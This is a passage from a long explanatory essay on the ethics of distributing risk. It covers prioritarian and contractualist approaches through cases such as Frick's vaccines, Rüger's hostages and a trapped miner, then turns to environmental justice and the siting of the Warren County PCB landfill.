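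Repeated choices give another reason to respect the preference for B. Suppose Rosa and Sam face the choice a hundred times, with small prizes at stake. Each time, B gives a prize of 1 to one of them at random, and C gives 0.4 to each. Choosing C every time gives each of them 40. If they choose B every time, each can expect 50, and there is about a 96 percent chance that neither gets less than 40. Applying Fleurbaey's rule to each round separately would mean choosing C every time, which would almost certainly leave both worse off. Applied to the final totals, the rule favours B. A planner who makes many decisions about the same people therefore has to consider those decisions together, although later choices cannot make up for a person's death.

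Another way to defend the principle is to define it more carefully. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that its usual statement is incomplete and favours a demanding reading, on which the principle recommends an option only if it is better for everyone, however we pick people out. "Rosa" has an even chance in B, but "the patient who gets the useless drug" has no chance and would do better under C. On this reading, the principle does not require the doctor to prefer B. It still favours A over C, because A gives each patient an even chance however we describe them.

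Fleurbaey considers a different objection more serious. Suppose the doctor is treating only Rosa, who prefers the new drug to the older treatment. Sam is healthy, and his well-being is 1 whatever happens. If Rosa takes the drug, the equivalent is 1 if she is cured and 0.25 if she dies, which averages 0.625. With the older treatment it is 0.67. Fleurbaey's rule therefore rejects the drug, even though the choice doesn't affect Sam, and Rosa would get the drug if she were the only person. The rule would allow the drug only if Sam's well-being were below about 0.14.

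The argument from full information does not apply here, since the doctor would give Rosa the drug if she knew it would work and the older treatment if she knew it would fail. The problem is also practical, because the people whom no present risk can affect include everyone who has already died. Whether a government should build a dam could therefore depend on how well people lived in the Middle Ages. Leaving out the dead would make the ranking of the same options depend on the date, which Fleurbaey considers a deep failure of rationality.

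He also proves that two principles together require us to rank options by a weighted sum of people's expected well-being, as in Harsanyi's theorem. The first is dominance. The second is that when a group shares a risk that affects nobody else, what is better for everyone in the group is better overall. So anyone who wants to keep dominance and care about inequality has to let the well-being of unaffected people influence the decision.

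### Equal risks and catastrophes

Many people would rank A below B because everyone might die under A, a reason that none of the three rules includes. Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, showed that a wish to avoid catastrophes conflicts with a wish to equalise risks if a planner scores results only by the number of deaths. Suppose the doctor can cure Rosa for certain and let Sam die, or give each of them a separate drug with an independent even chance of working. With the separate drugs, the probability of no deaths is one quarter, of one death one half, and of two deaths one quarter. If the planner prefers the separate drugs because they equalise the risks, the planner must also prefer an even chance of zero or two deaths to one certain death. This means preferring A to B, while someone who wants to avoid catastrophes prefers B.

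The same thing happens in larger groups. If a hundred people each face an independent 1 percent risk of death, there is about a 37 percent chance that nobody dies, a 37 percent chance of one death and a 26 percent chance of two or more. A lottery that picks exactly one victim gives everyone the same 1 percent risk without any chance of a second death. The conflict therefore depends on the risks being independent, and a planner who can draw lots avoids it. Even for two people, *Equity Axioms for Public Risks* (1984) found that six plausible conditions for sharing a risk of death could not all hold.

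In *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* (1982), most people preferred one certain death among N people to an independent 1/N risk of death for each person. The paper treats this as aversion to catastrophe rather than a preference for equity. But the victim was unidentified, so if chance picks the victim, everyone faces a 1/N risk under either option, and people who care about equal risks could also choose the certain death.

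Fleurbaey suspects that catastrophes seem especially bad because we imagine their effects on people outside the group, such as later generations. Two parents of a small child might take separate flights so that the child will not lose both. That is a good reason to prefer B to A, but it concerns the child's well-being, which Fleurbaey's rule would also count.

Often nobody knows how people's risks are connected. Blanchet, Liu and colleagues (2026) study this situation in *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity*, where "ambiguity" means uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. If Rosa and Sam each have an even chance of death and the doctor knows nothing else, the chance that both die could be anything from 0 to one half. B is at one end, A is at the other, and independent drugs are in the middle. If the doctor saves Rosa and lets Sam die, she knows there will be exactly one death.

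Blanchet and colleagues prove that this trade-off always holds in Keeney's setting. One plan divides survival chances at least as equally as another exactly when it allows every probability distribution of total deaths that the other allows. In their earthquake example, a city can fully protect two of three buildings or give each a two-thirds chance of standing. If it fully protects two, the third will certainly fall. If it protects all three equally, exactly one might still fall, but there could also be a one in three chance of losing all three.

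They also consider three people whose risks of death are 10, 50 and 90 percent. If the planner scores an outcome by the square of the number of deaths, the worst possible expected score is 2.9. Equalising the risks at 50 percent raises it to 4.5, while the best possible expected score stays at 2.5. A planner who prepares for the worst therefore has a reason to leave the risks unequal. That reason weakens as engineers learn which buildings are likely to fall together, and it disappears when officials can draw lots for a fixed number of victims.

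### Four patterns of risk

Bovens (2014), in *Evaluating risky prospects*, doubts that one ranking suits every case. He imagines an official deciding whether to regulate raw foods such as milk and eggs. Three people eat an unregulated food, with three equally likely outcomes. If the risk is correlated, all three die in one outcome and nobody dies in the others. If it is anti-correlated, one person dies in every outcome, a different one each time. If it is focused, the same person always dies. Regulation saves everyone, but each loses a third of the value of a healthy life. Average well-being is two thirds in all four cases, so a utilitarian is indifferent between them.

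The official may worry about unequal outcomes, catastrophes, unequal chances or the risk that each person runs. Whichever concern the official has, Bovens applies the same formula to it, averaging the square roots and squaring the result, and takes a plain average elsewhere.

| Concern | Correlated | Anti-correlated | Focused | Regulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal outcomes | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
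| Catastrophe | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Unequal chances | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Risk to each person | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Regulation is never worse than any other pattern, but if the official can regulate only one food, her choice depends on whether she is more concerned about catastrophe or inequality. Bovens suggests that catastrophe may matter more when the harm is death, and inequality when it is a ruinous medical bill. Concentrating risk is sometimes better. An admission test that reliably picks the best two of three applicants concentrates the risk of failure on the weakest, and few people would replace it with a test that leaves more to chance.

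These concerns also explain the earlier rules. Fleurbaey's rule reflects only a concern about unequal outcomes, so it ranks A, the correlated option, above B. Ex post prioritarianism ranks options the same way as a rule that weights concerns about unequal outcomes and catastrophes equally. The two concerns cancel out between A and B, so it scores them equally.

### Sixteen euros between two strangers

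Experiments can show whether people agree about such cases. In *Justice Under Uncertainty*, the economists Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl put 90 students at Maastricht University into groups of three. Two members of each group spent six minutes moving sliders on a screen, and could earn €8 each for a joint account. The third, an observer, divided the account between them and was paid a random amount that did not depend on the decision. In 28 of the 30 groups, both workers earned the maximum, so the observer had €16 to divide between two equally deserving people.

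Each observer divided the money between two workers seven times. One worker always received exactly what the observer gave, and in one problem the other worker did too. In the other six, a random factor multiplied the other worker's share, with known odds in four problems and unknown odds in two. The known odds left the share's expected value unchanged. The table leaves out the two problems with unknown odds.

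| What happened to the exposed worker's share | Average share, out of €16 |
|---|---|
| Nothing, no risk | €8.39 |
| Even chance of 1.5 times or half | €8.50 |
| 80 percent chance of 1.25 times, otherwise nothing | €8.13 |
| Even chance of double, otherwise nothing | €7.33 |
| 20 percent chance of five times, otherwise nothing | €5.10 |

Without risk, all but two observers split the money equally. Their choices varied under risk, so Cettolin and Riedl matched each observer to the closest of four views of justice, using the observer's guesses about how much the workers disliked risk. They classed 43 percent as equalising expected earnings, which always means an equal split. They classed another 36 percent as utilitarian, 14 percent as wanting final earnings to be as equal as possible, and the remaining 7 percent as wanting to equalise expected utility, which means paying the exposed worker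 extra for bearing the risk.

Observers' explanations in an earlier version of the study show the same disagreement. One gave the exposed worker more "to compensate the risk of him getting 0". Another gave that worker €3 when the share might be multiplied by five, because he would have €15 if he won and the other worker would have €13.

The percentages are less certain than the disagreement itself. With 28 observers, 7 percent is two people, and the earlier version, which used the observers' own attitudes to risk, classed 39 percent as equalising expected earnings and 29 percent as utilitarian. Two of the views are also hard to tell apart. If the workers dislike risk, the utilitarian division and the one that makes final earnings most equal are identical in the three problems in the table where the exposed worker might get nothing. When the share might be multiplied by five, for example,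 that worker gets €2.67 under both views, because a winner then ends up with €13.33, the same as the other worker. The only risky problem in the table that separates the two views is the one where the share is equally likely to be multiplied by 1.5 or halved, and the difference there is about €1.20 for typical attitudes to risk.

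## A vaccine that will kill some children

Unlike the rules that ranked the treatments for Rosa and Sam, contractualism does not add up or average people's well-being. In the version the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. A person can object to a principle only because of what it does to them, and this objection is called their complaint. Contractualists compare complaints one by one and look for the principle whose strongest complaint is weakest.

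*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer 2021) retells Scanlon's example of Jones, a worker suffering painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room. Stopping the shocks would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Millions of viewers would be upset, but none of them has a complaint nearly as strong as Jones's, and they cannot combine their complaints to outweigh his.

Comparing complaints is harder when nobody knows who will suffer. *Ex ante contractualism* measures a complaint by the person's prospects, so a small chance of a great harm makes a weak complaint. *Ex post contractualism* measures it by the harm someone will suffer, and counts that harm in full even if nobody yet knows who that will be. Scanlon took the ex post view in his book but has since changed his mind.

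### Three vaccines

*Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen 2019) quotes a case from Johann Frick (2015) on which the two views disagree. A virus will kill a million young children unless they are vaccinated, and the government can produce only one of two vaccines. Vaccine 1 will save every child's life, but the virus will still permanently paralyse one of each child's legs. Vaccine 2 gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of escaping unharmed, but if it fails, the child dies. The children's chances are independent, so about 1,000 will die, and nobody can tell beforehand which ones.

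Frick contrasts this with a third vaccine that will certainly fail 1,000 particular children, whom doctors have already identified by their genes, and will fully protect the rest. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) puts a healthy life at 10, life with a paralysed leg at 8 and death at 0. The table uses that scale to show how far below a healthy life a child might fall.

| Vaccine | Result | Largest expected loss for any child | Largest actual loss for any child |
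|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every child has a paralysed leg | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | Each child has a 1 in 1,000 chance of death | 0.01 | 10 |
| 3 | 1,000 known children die | 10 | 10 |

An ex ante contractualist judges by expected losses, so she chooses Vaccine 2 and ranks Vaccine 3 last. An ex post contractualist judges by actual losses and chooses Vaccine 1, because Vaccine 2 is almost certain to fail at least one child (the chance that it fails none is less than 1 in 10^400), and a child who dies has a stronger complaint than a child on crutches. On the ex post view, there is also little difference between Vaccines 2 and 3, although the 1,000 children whom Vaccine 3 fails never had any chance of being protected by it.

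Frick's main argument for Vaccine 2 starts with a single child, Clara. If she were the only child in danger, anyone who cared about her would choose Vaccine 2, because it gives her an expected level of 9.99 instead of 8. Nothing changes for Clara if a million children are in the same position. If a child then dies, the government can tell the parents that it chose what was best for their child given everything it knew. If it had chosen Vaccine 1, it could not say this to the children left on crutches.

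An ex post contractualist has to say that a child who dies in the mass programme has a complaint that Clara would not have if she alone faced the same gamble and died. The only difference is that somebody would have died in the mass programme even if that child had lived. Frick thinks this view strengthens one child's complaint by drawing on what happens to other children in other possible outcomes, which is a kind of adding up that contractualists are supposed to reject.

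Judging by outcomes does not by itself favour Vaccine 1. Fleurbaey's rule also judges by outcomes and gives extra weight to the worse off, yet when it uses square roots of well-being, it gives Vaccine 2 about 0.998 and Vaccine 1 0.8, on a scale where everyone being healthy is 1. Ex post contractualism favours Vaccine 1 because, besides judging by outcomes, it does not count how many children keep the use of their legs.

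### An unexploded mine and a medical lottery

The ex ante view has trouble with a case that Sophia Reibetanz published in 1998. A hundred labourers are about to till a field near a village, and the field contains one unexploded mine. They will work far enough apart that the mine will seriously injure exactly one of them. One villager can find and remove the mine, but she is weak and the weather is bad, so she would certainly catch pneumonia doing it. The injury is ten times as bad as the pneumonia.

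If the pneumonia counts as a harm of 1, each labourer faces a 1 percent chance of a harm of 10, an expected harm of 0.1. The villager therefore has the strongest ex ante complaint and may stay in bed. With only nine labourers, each would face an expected harm of 1.1, and she would have to get up. The mine would injure one person in either case, so the extra labourers only make the victim's complaint look smaller. Reibetanz argues that because we already know someone will be injured, not knowing who is no reason to discount the injury.

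The argument about Clara does not resolve this. Vaccine 2 improves every child's prospects, but the labourers and the villager want different things from the start. So someone could choose Vaccine 2 and still think the villager should get up.

Scanlon rejected the ex ante view for a different reason. Suppose a law picks a few people at random and forces them to undergo painful and dangerous medical experiments. If the experiments advance medicine enough, the law improves everyone's prospect, and nobody has an ex ante complaint against it. Frick replies with a *decomposition test*. When a principle governs a process with several stages, each voluntary act must be justifiable to each person at the time of the act. The law fails this test even if the draw passes, because by the time of the experiment a particular person faces certain harm and can object. Vaccine 2 passes, since every child's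 prospect is still good when the doctors give the injection, and they do nothing further to the children who turn out to be unlucky.

The factory draw passes the test too, although the manager sends an unwilling loser to the valve. Somebody has to be burned, so sparing the loser would give a colleague an equally strong complaint. The test rules out a lottery only if, after the draw, everyone else's complaints against calling it off would be weaker than the loser's complaint against going ahead.

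A wartime story shows how someone might get round the decomposition test. Steuwer takes it from Anatol Rapoport, who could not vouch for it. Pilots at an Allied base in the South Pacific had a one in four chance of surviving their missions. If half of them, chosen by lot, had flown one-way with extra bombs in place of fuel, the others could have stayed behind, and each pilot's chance before the draw would have been one in two. Out of a hundred pilots, 50 would have died instead of 75, but the base rejected the plan. The test supports that decision, because once he takes off, a pilot without enough fuel to return is certain to die. Steuwer then supposes that every pilot boards a plane and nobody, including the commanders, knows which planes carry the extra bombs. On the available information, each pilot now has an even chance of survival at take-off, so the order would pass the test, yet Steuwer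 finds it just as objectionable.

### Hostages behind glass

Rüger's objection to Frick also concerns ignorance. It targets the argument about Clara, though it is a problem for the decomposition test too. Suppose doctors have found exactly 1,000 children whom Vaccine 3 will fail, but a computer breakdown destroys the names. Each child's chance of death is again 1 in 1,000 given what anyone knows, so the argument about Clara supports the vaccine. If a technician recovers the file before the first injection, the same vaccine becomes impermissible. Rüger thinks nothing important has changed, because the same children would die.

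He makes the point more sharply with an example in which a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. Zeta is behind ordinary glass and the other 25 are behind heavy glass. Someone must tell the villain either to shoot at Zeta, which will kill her, or to shoot at the other 25, whose glass will stop the bullets but splinter and disfigure them slightly, leaving each at 9.5 out of 10. Contractualists would save Zeta, since none of the others would have a complaint as strong as hers.

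When the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is behind the ordinary glass, each hostage has an expected level of 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Ex ante contractualists must therefore let him kill the person in the weak box. On Rüger's figures, this holds whenever more than twenty other hostages would escape disfigurement, but not when fewer than twenty would. Contractualism was meant to prevent a large number of small harms from outweighing a death, but here the death is allowed if it prevents enough small harms. The decomposition test does not help, because the person deciding acts only once.

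Frick accepts that numbers can matter by changing each person's prospects, but denies that this adds people's complaints together. All 26 hostages would ask for the shot at the weak box if they knew no more than the person deciding. But a hostage who is already behind ordinary glass gains nothing from other people not knowing it. This objection seems strong where the facts already settle who will die, but it has less force against Vaccine 2 if the vaccine's failures really are a matter of chance.

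### Planes, red lights and drinking water

The usual objection to the ex post view is that it forbids too much. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, considers ten million people who live under flight paths and never fly. Each has a one in a million lifetime chance of serious injury from a falling piece of an aeroplane, so about ten will be injured. A ban on flying would harm no passenger as much as losing an arm harms a person, so the ex post view favours the ban. The same reasoning counts against higher speed limits and large building projects, since each will almost certainly kill somebody.

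Ex post contractualists can allow some of these risks. Ambulances that run red lights will occasionally kill people, but the complaints on both sides are equally serious because each concerns a death. If the ambulances save more lives than they take, Scanlon lets the larger number break the tie. This reasoning doesn't justify a dangerous activity that only saves people time or money.

They can also discount a harm when it probably won't happen to anyone. Steuwer shows that whether a policy is justified then depends on who makes the decision. Suppose polluted water will cost every Californian a little finger unless the authorities add a chemical that gives each person an independent one in 40 million chance of death. With about 40 million Californians, the chance that somebody dies is 63 percent, and an ex post contractualist would tell the state not to use the chemical. In Santa Barbara County,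 with about 450,000 people, the chance is just over 1 percent, which may be low enough to justify using it to save everyone's finger. If every local authority reasons this way, the whole state gets the chemical, even though the state government could not have justified adding it.

Steuwer also imagines a government that can deal with a comet in several ways. It can let Bob Johnson, a man in Florida, lose his leg, or it can move the danger to California, where the expected number of deaths is one.

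| Danger in California | Chance that anyone dies |
|---|---|
| Dust kills the one person with a particular gene | Certain |
| A wheel picks one victim at random | Certain |
| 40 million guns each fire with a 1 in 40 million chance | 63 percent |
| A gas has a 1 in 40 million chance of killing everyone | 1 in 40 million |

An ex post contractualist who discounts a complaint by the probability that someone will have it must protect the Californians from the wheel but expose them to the gas. Yet the expected deaths are the same, and only the gas could kill everyone in the state.

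### Adding the risk to the harm

Several philosophers have looked for a position between the two views, and Rüger surveys the field in *Contractualism and Risk* (2025). Suikkanen keeps the ex post view but adds a second complaint, about having had to live under a risk. If a man plays Russian roulette on Smith, Smith can object to the danger even if the gun does not fire, and to both the danger and the death if it does. Contractualists allow one person's complaints to add up, so Suikkanen combines the two.

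Under Vaccine 1, each child can complain about a paralysed leg and about having faced a certainty of paralysis. Under Vaccine 2, a child who dies can complain about the death and about having faced a 1 in 1,000 chance of it. Suikkanen argues that the risk under Vaccine 1 is much more serious because its probability is so much higher. If complaints about risk are strong enough, the paralysed child's combined complaint is stronger and Vaccine 2 is preferable.

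We can use Rüger's scale to work out how strong complaints about risk must be, if we assume that they are proportional to the expected loss. Let each unit of expected loss count k times as much as a unit of actual loss. The combined complaint is then 2 + 2k against Vaccine 1 and 10 + 0.01k against Vaccine 2, so the first is larger only if k is above about 4. A child's certainty of a paralysed leg would have to count for four times as much as the paralysis. That weighting would also make Smith's complaint about a one in six risk two thirds as strong as his complaint about being shot dead, whereas Suikkanen allows that it may be much weaker. He says that some version of his view will match whatever moral judgements people start with, but a theory that can fit any judgement gives little help in choosing between judgements.

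Suikkanen defines a risk by how bad a possible harm is and how likely it is, and he never mentions what it is like to live with one. On his view, a baby who knows nothing of the virus has the same complaint as a ten-year-old who lies awake worrying about it. Felt uncertainty would instead favour Vaccine 1, which leaves no family in doubt, while Vaccine 2 gives a million families something to worry about. But each family's worry would give it only a weak complaint, and many parents would dread certain paralysis more than a remote chance of death.

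### Luckless children and doomed ones

Steuwer takes the ex ante view but discounts a harm only if chance has yet to settle who will suffer it. If the facts already settle who will die, that person's complaint counts in full, even if nobody can identify them. He would therefore let Bob Johnson lose his leg to prevent the dust, which is certain to kill the Californian with the gene, but he would save Bob's leg if the alternative were the wheel, the guns or the gas. The lost computer file and the opaque boxes make no difference on this view, because the fates of the doomed children and the person behind the weak glass are already fixed. The villager also could not stay in bed if each labourer already had a plot, because the one whose plot contains the mine is certain to be injured.

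Steuwer supports the distinction with Broome's account of fairness, on which a loser who once had a chance has a weaker complaint than one who never did. In Frick's case, this makes Vaccine 2 acceptable if it fails because of random mutations, but unacceptable if it fails children who carry a certain gene. Parents could not tell which was the cause, and the same number of children would die either way. If a gene were responsible, the government would have to choose the vaccine that leaves a million children with a paralysed leg, even if Vaccine 2 would fail only one child.

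Steuwer argues that a risk can be open even if everything has a cause, because whether an event is open depends on the level at which we describe the world. The movements of every particle may fix how a coin will land, but nobody can choose to toss a coin with exactly that force, and for moral purposes we should describe the options people have. A coin about to be tossed has a real chance of landing heads, unlike one already lying under someone's hand. Road deaths are a matter of chance in this sense, so the view permits driving.

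Steuwer's view still has an awkward result. If the wheel killed ten Californians instead of one, he would continue to save Bob's leg, because each Californian's risk would be only one in four million. He compares this to the familiar view that we may not violate one person's rights just to produce a better outcome, and he accepts that enough deaths would override it.

### Fifty cents or half a million dollars

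Endörfer thinks the ex ante view cannot explain why people injured by a permitted risk should be compensated. Jeb, an Amish farmer who lives under a flight path, loses his left arm to a piece that falls from an aeroplane. One scheme would pay $500,000 to each person who is hit, enough to make up for the loss. Another would pay 50 cents to everyone at risk and nothing more to the injured. With ten million people and ten expected injuries, either scheme would cost about $5 million and each person's expected payment would be 50 cents, so neither is better when judged by people's prospects. If the second scheme paid a dollar, it would be better on the ex ante view, even though Jeb would receive only a dollar for the loss of his arm.

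Yunmeng Cai, who defends guaranteed compensation, answers that the guarantee reduces the fear of everyone at risk. Endörfer replies that people live with tiny risks every day without much fear, and that a small extra payment could make up for any fear they do feel. Fear also seems to be the wrong explanation for why victims should be compensated. If Jeb had never heard that parts fall off aeroplanes, he would not have been afraid, but he would have just as good a claim to help with his missing arm.

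A better answer is that most people would rather be insured, since $500,000 is worth much more to someone who has just lost an arm than 50 cents is to anybody. Endörfer says that a large enough payment in advance, such as $10,000, would still persuade people. That would cost $100 billion, and the passengers who paid for it could reasonably object. But a much smaller sum might be enough. If people would accept $5 each, the cost would be $50 million, which a hundred million passengers could cover at 50 cents each. Jeb would then get $5.

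The ex ante contractualist can also appeal to a separate duty to help injured people when the burden of helping is small. Endörfer argues that if this duty covers only emergency care, it leaves Jeb much worse off than he needs to be. If it covers the full $500,000, ex post contractualists can permit air travel too, because the victims will not end up with a great loss. That would remove one of the main advantages of the ex ante view, but only for harms that money can compensate for. No payment can compensate a dead child, so the ex post view still rejects Vaccine 2. Endörfer accepts that the ex post view would also forbid flights over people's houses if the debris killed them, and suggests that airlines should perhaps fly elsewhere.

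### A trapped miner

Frick's last group of cases is about whether an identified victim deserves priority. In one, a mine shaft has collapsed on Gareth, who will die within days unless his employers spend all the available money on a rescue. They could instead spend it on making the mine safer, which would cut the risk of a fatal accident for each of 100 colleagues from 3 percent to 1 percent and save two lives on average.

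On the ex ante view, Gareth takes priority because he faces certain death, while each colleague faces only a slightly higher risk. But the same comparison would favour Gareth over a million colleagues, of whom the safety work would save about 20,000. Frick concedes that the safety work should go ahead in that case, and says that contractualism gives only one of several kinds of moral reason. On the ex post view, Gareth and a colleague who dies later have equal complaints, so the numbers seem to favour the safety work in both cases. Rüger points out that the two lives it would save in the smaller case are only an average. The chance that at least two colleagues would die without the safety work is about 60 percent, so an ex post contractualist could still rescue Gareth.

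Suikkanen gives Gareth another complaint. People promise, openly or tacitly, to help one another in emergencies. If Gareth is left in the shaft, he cannot rely on that promise, whereas colleagues who die in later accidents have not been abandoned. This would break the tie in his favour. But with a million colleagues, the danger of living under a policy that always puts rescue first outweighs this complaint.

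*Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* (Zameska 2025) argues for favouring identified victims. In its example, someone must either shoot at a person with a revolver that has one bullet in its six chambers, or destroy a closed box that has a one in six chance of containing a person. The expected deaths are equal. Zameska, who takes the ex post view, would destroy the box, because contractualists owe justification only to people who exist. If the box is empty, sparing it means endangering a real person for nobody's sake. But the argument also seems to favour destroying the box if there is a one in six chance that it contains a hundred people, which raises the expected deaths to almost 17. Zameska attributes this to contractualism's general refusal to add up different people's claims. The argument also does little for Gareth, whose 100 colleagues certainly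 exist, though it would help him more against miners who have not yet been hired.

Stefánsson's *Identified Person “Bias” as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances* defends rescuing the trapped miner without relying on contractualism. It applies the principle from the kidney case, that an increase in someone's chance of survival matters more when the chance is low. If we take the square root of each chance, as the rules for Rosa and Sam did with well-being, raising Gareth's chance from 0 to 1 is worth 1. The table shows what the safety work would be worth.

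| Colleagues | Each one's chance of survival | Expected lives saved | Value of the safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 97 to 98 percent | 1 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 97 to 99 percent | 2 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 20 to 21 percent | 1 | 1.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 97 to 99 percent | 20,000 | about 10,100 |

With these weights, Gareth takes priority unless the safety work would save about twice as many lives, and the million clearly take priority over him. He also loses priority if his colleagues are in nearly as much danger. Stefánsson counts this as a strength, because a poor country where many people are likely to die young then has less reason to spend heavily on a few patients in immediate danger. The square root is only an illustration, and Stefánsson allows that chances may start to matter more again when someone is almost certain to survive. Gareth's colleagues may be in that range, which would strengthen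 the case for the safety work.

Stefánsson bases the trapped miner's claim on the miner's actual chance of survival, which is close to zero whether or not the rescuers know he is Gareth. Suppose they can hear tapping from the shaft but have lost the list of who was on shift. As far as they know, any of the 101 miners could be down there, so a rescue would lower each miner's risk of death by about 1 percentage point, and the safety work would lower it by about 2. If complaints depend on what the rescuers know, the rescuers should choose the safety work until somebody finds the list, and then the rescue.

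## Unequal risks between groups

Contractualists compare people's complaints one at a time, so it usually makes no difference to them whether the people at risk come from the same district, though many other people think it matters. Suppose a city has two neighbourhoods of 5,000 people each, one much poorer than the other, and must choose a route for a chemical pipeline. Either route would put 1,000 people at a 1 percent risk of a serious lung disease, so ten people would fall ill on average. The split route passes 500 people in each neighbourhood, while the southern route passes 1,000 people in the poorer one.

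| Measure | Split route | Southern route |
|---|---|---|
| Expected illnesses | 10 | 10 |
| Highest risk to any one person | 1% | 1% |
| Total on the weighting curve | 67 | 67 |
| Total stress, from p × (1 − p) | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Average risk in the richer neighbourhood | 0.1% | 0 |
| Average risk in the poorer neighbourhood | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The routes score the same on every measure that ignores who the people are. They score the same on stress if people in both neighbourhoods respond to a 1 percent risk in the same way. Only the averages for the two neighbourhoods differ.

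A prioritarian can also distinguish between the routes if she considers people's whole lives rather than the disease alone. Suppose a healthy life is worth 1 in the richer neighbourhood and 0.64 in the poorer one, and the disease takes 0.36 from anyone who gets it. If she takes the square root of each life's value, each illness counts as a loss of 0.20 for a richer person and 0.27 for a poorer one. The expected loss is 2.35 on the split route and 2.71 on the southern route, so she prefers the split route without referring to neighbourhoods. But if the two neighbourhoods were equally prosperous and differed only in race, she would again be indifferent between the routes. Only someone who cares how the risk is divided between the races would then have a reason to choose.

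### A landfill in Warren County

In the summer of 1978, the Ward Transformer Company paid a trucking firm to dump liquid containing PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, along country roads in North Carolina at night. According to NCpedia's *PCB Protests* (2012), this contaminated the soil along 240 miles of road in 14 counties, and the state had to clean it up.

*Siting of Hazardous Waste Landfills* (1983), by the US Congress's investigative agency, the General Accounting Office, describes how North Carolina chose a landfill site for the contaminated soil. Officials thought it too expensive to truck the soil to an existing landfill in Alabama, and the Environmental Protection Agency had not approved burning it or treating it by the roadside. They considered more than 90 sites in the state and narrowed them to two, in Chatham County and Warren County, which they rated as essentially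 equivalent. The Warren site was available, but the Chatham site was public land that the county refused to sell and the state had no power to take.

Black people made up 66 percent of the 804 residents of Shocco Township, where the Warren site lay, and 60 percent of the county, but only 22 percent of the state. About 32 percent of the township's residents lived below the poverty line, compared with 14 percent of the state's.

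The state bought the land in December 1978 and held a public hearing the next month. Lawsuits delayed construction until June 1982. The local branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, then asked a federal court to stop the landfill, arguing that it was racially discriminatory. The judge refused, noting that nobody in the earlier hearings and lawsuits had suggested that race was a motive. Protesters blocked the trucks for seven weeks and police made more than 500 arrests. According to UNC Libraries, the state still brought in more than 7,000 truckloads of soil.

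The state's environmental study found that the site met the requirements for soil, terrain and groundwater, but the UNC Exchange Project (2018) describes it as incompatible with EPA guidelines. The state decontaminated the soil more than twenty years later, after continued pressure from residents.

If the two sites really were equivalent, their neighbours were in the same position as the two patients who needed one kidney, and a coin toss would have given them an equal chance of avoiding the waste. The state could not offer one because Chatham County could refuse the waste. State officials may never have considered anyone's race, but they sent the waste to the place that was less able to refuse it.

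### Where hazardous waste goes

Those arrested included Walter Fauntroy, a member of Congress who helped commission the GAO's investigation. It covered the four commercial or stand-alone hazardous waste landfills in eight southeastern states, three of which were in mostly Black areas. Four sites are too few to establish a pattern, and the GAO did not examine why the sites were chosen or whether they endangered people living nearby.

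A national study, the United Church of Christ's *Toxic Wastes and Race in the United States*, followed in 1987. On average, minorities made up 12 percent of the population in communities with no commercial hazardous waste facility, 24 percent in those with one, and 38 percent in those with at least two or with one of the country's five largest landfills. Race predicted where facilities were located better than income or house values did.

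Later researchers disagreed. In *Hazardous and Nonhazardous Waste* (1995), the GAO reviewed ten studies, mostly of hazardous waste. Three found that minorities were more likely to live near the sites, four did not, and three gave mixed results. The GAO also surveyed ordinary municipal landfills and found that, for 73 percent of those in metropolitan areas, minorities made up a smaller share of the population within a mile than in the rest of the county.

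Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers define "near". Many early studies compared census tracts that contained a facility with tracts that did not. Suppose a facility stands just inside the edge of a large, mostly white tract, and mostly Black families live across the boundary. This method counts white residents miles away as neighbours of the facility and Black residents next door as living elsewhere. *Which came first, people or pollution?* (Mohai and Saha, 2015) reports that 71 percent of the country's commercial hazardous waste facilities are within half a mile of a tract boundary. Researchers who instead draw a circle around each facility find much larger disparities. *Toxic Wastes and Race at Twenty* (Bullard, Mohai and colleagues, 2007) took this approach. According to Black Agenda Report's summary, it found that people of colour were 56 percent of those living within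 3 kilometres of a facility and 30 percent of those living farther away. This implies that a person of colour was nearly three times as likely as a white person to live that close.

Those figures do not show whether the facilities or the minority residents came first. Companies may put waste where minorities already live, or a facility may lower house prices so that richer residents leave and poorer ones move in. Mohai and Saha tested both explanations on 319 facilities that opened between 1966 and 1995. When the facilities opened, the surrounding areas already had a higher share of minority residents than the rest of the country. White residents were moving out and Hispanic and Asian residents were moving in, but where earlier census data existed, they showed that these changes had usually begun before the facility opened. There was little net movement of Black residents.

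Even if the waste arrived after the residents, the reason might be price, politics or prejudice. Companies want cheap land, and they want to avoid places where residents can organise, hire lawyers and call their representatives. In a companion review, Mohai and Saha (2015) add that past discrimination can affect where companies build now. Officials once zoned land beside minority districts for industry, so a company looking for industrial land today will often find it there. The same review describes two national studies from the 1990s, by Oakes and colleagues and by Been and Gupta, that used the census-tract method and found no good evidence that companies chose Black areas.

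Mohai and Saha conclude that discrimination and political weakness explain the disparities best, but their statistics support this more firmly for some periods than for others. Once they allowed for property values, education and occupations, a larger Black population made a new facility more likely only between 1976 and 1985, while a larger Hispanic population did so in four of the six periods. Property values made no clear difference before 1981 but did afterwards, so cheap land probably explains part of the later pattern.

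### The 1994 order and its revocation

In February 1994 President Bill Clinton signed Executive Order 12898, which told federal agencies to make environmental justice part of their decisions by asking whether their programmes placed an unequal burden on minorities and people with low incomes. The order had limited power over where landfills went, because states and local governments choose the sites. The GAO noted that the EPA usually began its permit process after those governments had approved a site. The GAO also found very little information on whether living near waste harmed minorities' health more than other people's, and the EPA's models predicted few extra cancer deaths.

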